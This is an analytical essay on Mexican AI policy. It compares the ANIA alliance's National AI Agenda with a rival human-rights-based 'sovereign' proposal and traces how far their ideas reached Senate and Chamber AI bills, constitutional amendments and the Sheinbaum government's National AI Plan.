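On 10 August 2024, nine Mexican specialists published an alternative. *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024) calls for a "sovereign" AI policy built on human rights, substantive equality, social justice, environmental protection and democratic values. Some of the specialists were the government's nominees to the Global Partnership on AI, and the others belonged to the Mexican branch of a feminist AI research network. All wrote in a personal capacity and addressed the paper first to those in power, including the incoming president.

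They use "sovereignty" to mean that Mexico should start from its own population's needs and decide which part of AI production to take on, from collecting data to building finished systems, without necessarily making everything itself. They argue that many countries of the global South now supply natural resources, data, cheap labour and customers, but have little say in how the world governs AI.

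Much of their programme overlaps with ANIA's. Both groups want stronger data protection, more research, better education, and training throughout working life. They differ most clearly in four areas.

The first is participation. Ricaurte and colleagues want the people AI is most likely to harm, including indigenous people, people with disabilities, migrants and platform workers, to help make decisions throughout a system's life. They say earlier initiatives did not take these groups into account.

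They also want to put more limits on the state, through rules for police and military AI that prevent mass surveillance and transparent contracts when public bodies buy AI systems. García Giorganaa and colleagues list neither measure among ANIA's recommendations.

Ricaurte and colleagues ask for human rights analysis before, during and after a system's use, records that let auditors trace what the system did, and penalties large enough to deter privacy violations. They also want people harmed by a system to have a right to redress. ANIA prefers flexible rules and self-regulation, which leaves more of this to companies.

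Finally, they want investment in sustainable public infrastructure, including computing capacity and data centres that use less energy and water. They would also support technology cooperatives and help digital workers to organise. These proposals address the objection of Robles Belmont and Sued more directly than the Agenda does, but the 14 main recommendations do not specify amounts or which existing spending should be cut.

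The strongest argument for ANIA's approach is funding. Mexico spends little on research and development, so a plan that brings in private investors could start sooner than one that depends on a large public budget. ANIA also named a coordinating institution, whereas Ricaurte and colleagues ask for a later strategy to identify the responsible bodies. Gradual rules are easier to correct if the technology changes. ANIA had a channel into Congress as well, and at the presentation Ibarra credited senators of all parties with reaching a consensus on the proposal.

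ANIA is harder to defend on participation, because trade unions and indigenous organisations appear to have been absent from its working groups. Its recommendation to protect minorities does not give them a say in what that protection should be.

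## Did the proposals reach the AI bills and federal policy?

In April 2025, eleven months after presenting the Agenda, ANIA gave the Senate AI commission the CAF case study of the alliance's own model, written by Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda. According to Mexico Business News, several Senate commissions were to study it and draft a comprehensive legislative proposal, and legislators named a Mexican AI law as the next step.

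The report lists three obstacles: little participation by the federal government, technical barriers to adopting AI, and political turnover. ANIA was especially exposed to turnover because it depended heavily on one senator, Lagunes, whose legislature ended in August 2024. Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda wanted ANIA to become a permanent advisory body to give it continuity and legitimacy. There is no known decision granting it that status, and the handover is its latest documented activity.

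### The Senate's own consultation

The Senate AI commission, chaired by Rolando Zapata Bello of the opposition PRI, held its own expert hearings. Energy Magazine covered one on health, human rights and digital wellbeing, and reported that the Senate would base a legal framework on the hearings.

The commission later approved a work plan for the legislative year that began in September 2025. According to Vocero, Zapata Bello presented it as continuing the previous year's work, when the national debate on AI had opened. That account leaves out ANIA's 2023 working groups.

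Vocero reported that Zapata Bello wanted a basic law to regulate and encourage the use of AI, and a separate national plan or strategy to align the work of government, companies, universities and civil society. ANIA had also wanted legislation and a national policy. The commission therefore took on much of ANIA's task, but there is little sign that it used ANIA's text as a starting point.

El Cronista reported that by late April 2026, after ten months of consultation, the Senate had presented a proposed law. Under the proposal, a National AI Authority would coordinate policy, issue certificates and impose penalties. It would also set up an advisory council with members from the public, private, academic and social sectors, the same four that ANIA brought together. The council would fill the permanent advisory role that ANIA had sought, but El Cronista does not mention a place for ANIA on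 it.

### Does Congress have the power to pass an AI law?

Article 73 of the Constitution lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate. Article 124 leaves any power that the Constitution does not expressly give to federal officials to the states or Mexico City. Article 73 did not list AI when legislators began filing bills, so they disagreed about whether Congress could act.

In May 2023 the PAN deputy Loyola Vera argued in *Ley para la Regulación Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial y la Robótica* that Congress could legislate on AI. He reasoned that AI is an information technology because it uses algorithms and mathematical models to process data, and that section XVII of article 73 of the constitution already covers information and communication technologies. Six months later, in *Ley que Regula el Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, Madero Muñoz (2023) relied instead on section X,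 which covers commerce among other subjects.

In *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto*, Sanmiguel Sánchez (2025), a senator from Loyola's own party, proposed removing the doubt by adding the words "inteligencia artificial" to section XVII. She noted that the previous legislature had debated whether AI was a federal matter. She argued that an express power would let Congress pass a broad, flexible law, leave fast-changing details to administrative rules, and make clear which tasks belong to the federation and which to the states.

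Loyola's reading is plausible for a law about software but weaker for one that also sets duties for state governments, schools and hospitals. A company fined under such a law could challenge Congress's authority in court. Delay, however, could leave each state to write its own law. Yeidckol Polevnsky, a senator for the Labour Party (PT), told the Senate AI commission that work on a general law should start before that happened, Vocero reported.

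Governing and opposition parties have both supported an amendment to give Congress power over AI, cybersecurity and neurorights. MVS Noticias' *Senadores impulsan iniciativa sobre inteligencia artificial, ciberseguridad y 'neuroderechos'* (2023) reported on a Senate initiative whose backers included Eduardo Ramírez Aguilar of Morena, Xóchitl Gálvez of the PAN and Beatriz Paredes of the PRI. They cited US research on jobs and wages as well as the spread of cybercrime.

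In August 2025 Eruviel Ávila Villegas, a Green Party deputy, submitted another cross-party amendment, on AI and emerging technologies, according to the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025), the deputies' official gazette. A year later Gabriela Jiménez, deputy leader of Morena's group in the Chamber of Deputies, proposed giving Congress the power to pass laws on "the use and implementation" of AI systems, Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026) reported. La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026) reported that she would amend section XVII, the same passage Sanmiguel chose. The government and the opposition thus largely agree on the change, and party disagreement alone does not explain the delay.

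It is unclear whether the amendment has passed. On 14 September 2026, La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* reported that a parliamentary group would support President Claudia Sheinbaum's call for AI regulation "una vez aprobada la reforma constitucional", which can mean either "once the reform passes" or "now that it has passed".

Eight days later, *México avanza hacia una ley de IA entre alertas* (2026), a report from the news agency EFE published by ABC Color, described Congress as moving towards a general AI law in late 2026. In November, specialists, officials and business people at a conference were still warning that AI was advancing faster than the law, according to El Imparcial's *México enfrenta el reto de regular la inteligencia artificial ante los riesgos* (2026).

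### How much of ANIA is in the bills?

A bill that cites ANIA or the Agenda would be the best evidence of influence. A bill that contains a distinctive ANIA proposal would be weaker evidence, because legislators could have found the idea elsewhere. Common themes such as data protection and risk-based rules prove very little, since they also appear in European law and much of the international debate.

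Besides the bills already mentioned, deputies and senators filed several proposals for a full AI law after the Agenda came out. The Gaceta Parlamentaria published one by Jiménez and other Morena deputies on 30 April 2025 and another by the Green deputy Óscar Bautista Villegas that September. Two senators followed, Guerra Mena (2025) with the *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* and Ruiz Ruiz with the *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*.

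| Date | Author and party | Main mechanism | Link to ANIA | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Loyola (PAN) | Ethics law for AI and robotics | None found; predates the Agenda | Not passed by September 2026 |
| September 2023 | Senators from several parties | Constitutional power over AI, cybersecurity and neurorights | Common themes; predates the Agenda | Not in force by August 2026 |
| November 2023 | Madero (Grupo Plural) | Law on the use of AI | Author spoke at ANIA events; predates the Agenda | Not passed by September 2026 |
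| February 2025 | Sanmiguel (PAN) | Constitutional power over AI | None found | Not in force by August 2026 |
| April 2025 | Jiménez and others (Morena) | Risk levels, public register, audits and a sandbox | One distinctive proposal, the sandbox | Not passed by September 2026 |
| August 2025 | Ávila and others (PVEM and other parties) | Constitutional changes on AI and emerging technologies | Same party as Lagunes | Not in force by August 2026 |
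| September 2025 | Bautista (PVEM) | General law on ethical and technological development | Same party as Lagunes | Not passed by September 2026 |
| December 2025 | Guerra (PVEM) | National agency, council and plan; risk levels | Common themes; author commented on ANIA's report | Not passed by September 2026 |
| February 2026 | Ruiz (Morena) | Regulatory agency, national strategy and neurorights | One distinctive proposal, neurorights; possible indirect source | Not passed by September 2026 |
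| By April 2026 | Senate proposal | National authority, advisory council and neurorights | Neurorights; council resembles ANIA | Not passed by September 2026 |
| August 2026 | Jiménez (Morena) | Constitutional power over AI | Common theme | Vote unconfirmed |

No known AI bill has Lagunes as its main author. She may have backed the September 2023 initiative, since MVS Noticias names only some of its supporters. The initiative covered two of the three subjects for which ANIA formed technical subgroups, and she thought constitutional reform was the urgent step. The initiative could therefore have come from the same discussions as the Agenda, but not from the Agenda itself.

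ANIA's influence is easier to rule out for Loyola's bill, because he relied on a legal memorandum dated 8 March 2023, six weeks before ANIA's launch. The "Alianza en Inteligencia Artificial" mentioned in his preamble was a separate research consortium that the science council Conacyt had set up in 2018.

#### The Morena deputies' bill

The bill from Jiménez and her colleagues came closest to ANIA's sandbox proposal. It would let companies, institutions and research centres test systems in limited real conditions under regulators' supervision. ANIA's report is an unlikely source, because the bill appeared within days of the news of the report's handover. The bill could have drawn on the Agenda, which had been public for almost a year, but the idea of sandboxes was also already public in other countries.

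The bill also covers who pays when an AI system causes harm, which ANIA left open. For high-risk systems, including those used in health care, victims would not have to prove intent or negligence. Companies involved in the same system would share liability unless they could show a clear division of duties. If nobody could identify the responsible party, or that party was insolvent, a compensation fund could pay. A patient whose eye disease went undetected would have a better chance of compensation than under current law. The bill would also ban AI diagnoses without a doctor's review.

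In other respects the bill is closer to the specialists' rival "sovereign" policy. Operators of high-risk systems would have to assess possible harm before using them and keep a technical log for at least five years. Public bodies would avoid mass surveillance and prioritize, where possible, systems that Mexican institutions developed or validated. The resemblance suggests that ANIA was only one of several possible influences, though it does not prove that the deputies borrowed from the specialists.

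#### Guerra and Ruiz

Guerra belongs to Lagunes's party, worked with the Senate AI commission and commented publicly when ANIA delivered its report, so she was well placed to carry ANIA's proposals into law. Her preamble covers several of the Agenda's subjects, including training for students and workers, copyright and data centres' water use, but it doesn't mention ANIA or the Agenda. She takes her definition of an AI system from the EU's AI regulation.

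She wants a national AI agency, council and technology centre, whereas ANIA proposed an AI office inside a wider digital agency. She also defines an "electronic person", a digital legal entity that can have obligations but no rights. The published summaries of the Agenda do not include this idea.

Ruiz's bill has more of ANIA's distinctive content. It recognises five neurorights: autonomy of the will, physical and psychological integrity, non-discrimination, privacy, and fairness without undue neurological manipulation. It would also require the executive to publish a national AI strategy within 180 days of the law taking effect.

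Her agency would have much more power than the coordinating office described in the summaries of ANIA's proposal. It would sit under the science ministry, classify systems by risk, investigate complaints and issue binding opinions on AI that federal bodies plan to buy or use. Penalties could extend to withdrawing a system from the market or closing a platform. But the bill penalises the use of unauthorised high-risk systems without explaining how to obtain authorisation. It also doesn't provide for regulatory sandboxes, although Ruiz notes that other countries' strategies have included them.

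Ruiz names neither ANIA nor the Agenda, but there may be an indirect connection. She cites a study on a national AI strategy and "the relevance of the Sandbox" without naming its author, and shortly afterwards calls for an agency covering digital development, innovation and emerging technologies such as AI. The British embassy, ANIA's partner in a joint analysis, had recommended a very similar agency. The study could be a product of that work, but the similarity doesn't prove it.

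The Senate's April 2026 proposal is the closest of the later texts to ANIA's discussions. It combines neurorights with the four-sector council and would ban the use of AI to manipulate elections for undemocratic ends, a risk Lagunes had raised at an ANIA session in 2023. But the senators had also held ten months of hearings, where they could have heard the same ideas.

In mid-2026 the Morena deputy Claudia Rivera Vivanco urged her colleagues to start committee work on her own AI initiative, which emphasises privacy, transparency and anti-corruption measures, according to Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial*.

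### Federal policy under Sheinbaum

Sheinbaum took office in October 2024, and her government soon created the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency (ATDT), the new federal institution that most resembles ANIA's proposed National Digital Agency. But Sheinbaum had already created a digital innovation agency as head of Mexico City's government, years before ANIA existed, and that agency is a more likely model for the ATDT than the Agenda is.

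On 29 January 2026, before Congress passed an AI law, the government presented the Chapultepec Principles, ten ethical principles for adopting AI. Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reports that they require algorithmic transparency and a human to be responsible for every automated public decision. Both points appeared in the conclusions of ANIA's working groups, but they are also standard in international guidance, including UNESCO's.

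A National AI Plan followed in April, though it attracted wide attention only in September. Its stated aim is to avoid technological dependence on foreign corporations. These are its main projects, according to Aristegui Noticias:

- about 6 billion pesos for a supercomputer, Coatlicue, with the first stone due in June 2026
- a public training centre with 10,000 students in its first intake and free courses
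- an "AI Factory" of 100 experts, which consolidated six priority projects in its first year
- US$7 million to modernise a government data centre in Aguascalientes, with a second site planned in Tulancingo.

The training centre fits ANIA's call to prepare young people and retrain workers. The supercomputer addresses a weakness that UNESCO had found and that ANIA, according to its academic critics, did not make a priority. The plan's emphasis on public infrastructure and sovereignty is closer to the specialists' rival policy than to the Agenda's reliance on private investment. The plan still involves foreign companies, since the training centre works with 14 global technology firms.

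Aristegui Noticias's account of the plan does not mention ANIA. It uses both "plan" and "national strategy" for the same document, so the strategy reported in October 2026 may be the April plan under another name, but this is unconfirmed. After the plan appeared, specialists told EFE in late September that Mexico still lacked a national vision of the role it wanted to play in AI, ABC Color reported.

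Sheinbaum treated the debate as unfinished in June 2026, when she called for a broad conversation about how the state and society should take part in technological change, according to El Imparcial's *Sheinbaum plantea discutir el uso de inteligencia artificial y regulación de plataformas* (2026).

### The end of INAI and IFT

The Agenda's proposal to strengthen the data protection and telecommunications regulators, INAI and IFT, soon became out of date. UNESCO's advice also relied on these regulators, but a constitutional reform abolished both in December 2024. The federal anti-corruption ministry took over data protection in March 2025, and a new telecommunications commission attached to the ATDT replaced IFT later that year.

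The change affects the AI bills directly. Jiménez and her colleagues, for example, list the anti-corruption ministry among the authorities that would apply their law. A ministry can investigate and fine companies, but it is less well placed than an autonomous body to challenge another ministry's use of personal data or algorithms. Congress also replaced the personal data law for private parties in March 2025. INAI had asked for a reform, but it was abolished before it could enforce the new law.

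### A new alliance between Congress and business

On 2 September 2026, Congress and the business council CCE launched the Alianza Nacional Digital. Simón describes it as a permanent mechanism for dialogue that will bring technical knowledge and international experience to legislative debates. Its subjects include AI, cybersecurity, data protection, digital finance, infrastructure, talent and digital trade.

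The new alliance has, at least formally, the permanent role in lawmaking that ANIA requested in 2025, but its purpose is narrower. It aims to help legislators and technology companies work together more closely and to encourage investment and innovation, whereas ANIA also included academics and civil society. If the new alliance becomes Congress's main source of advice on AI, companies will have a regular channel to legislators that other groups may lack.
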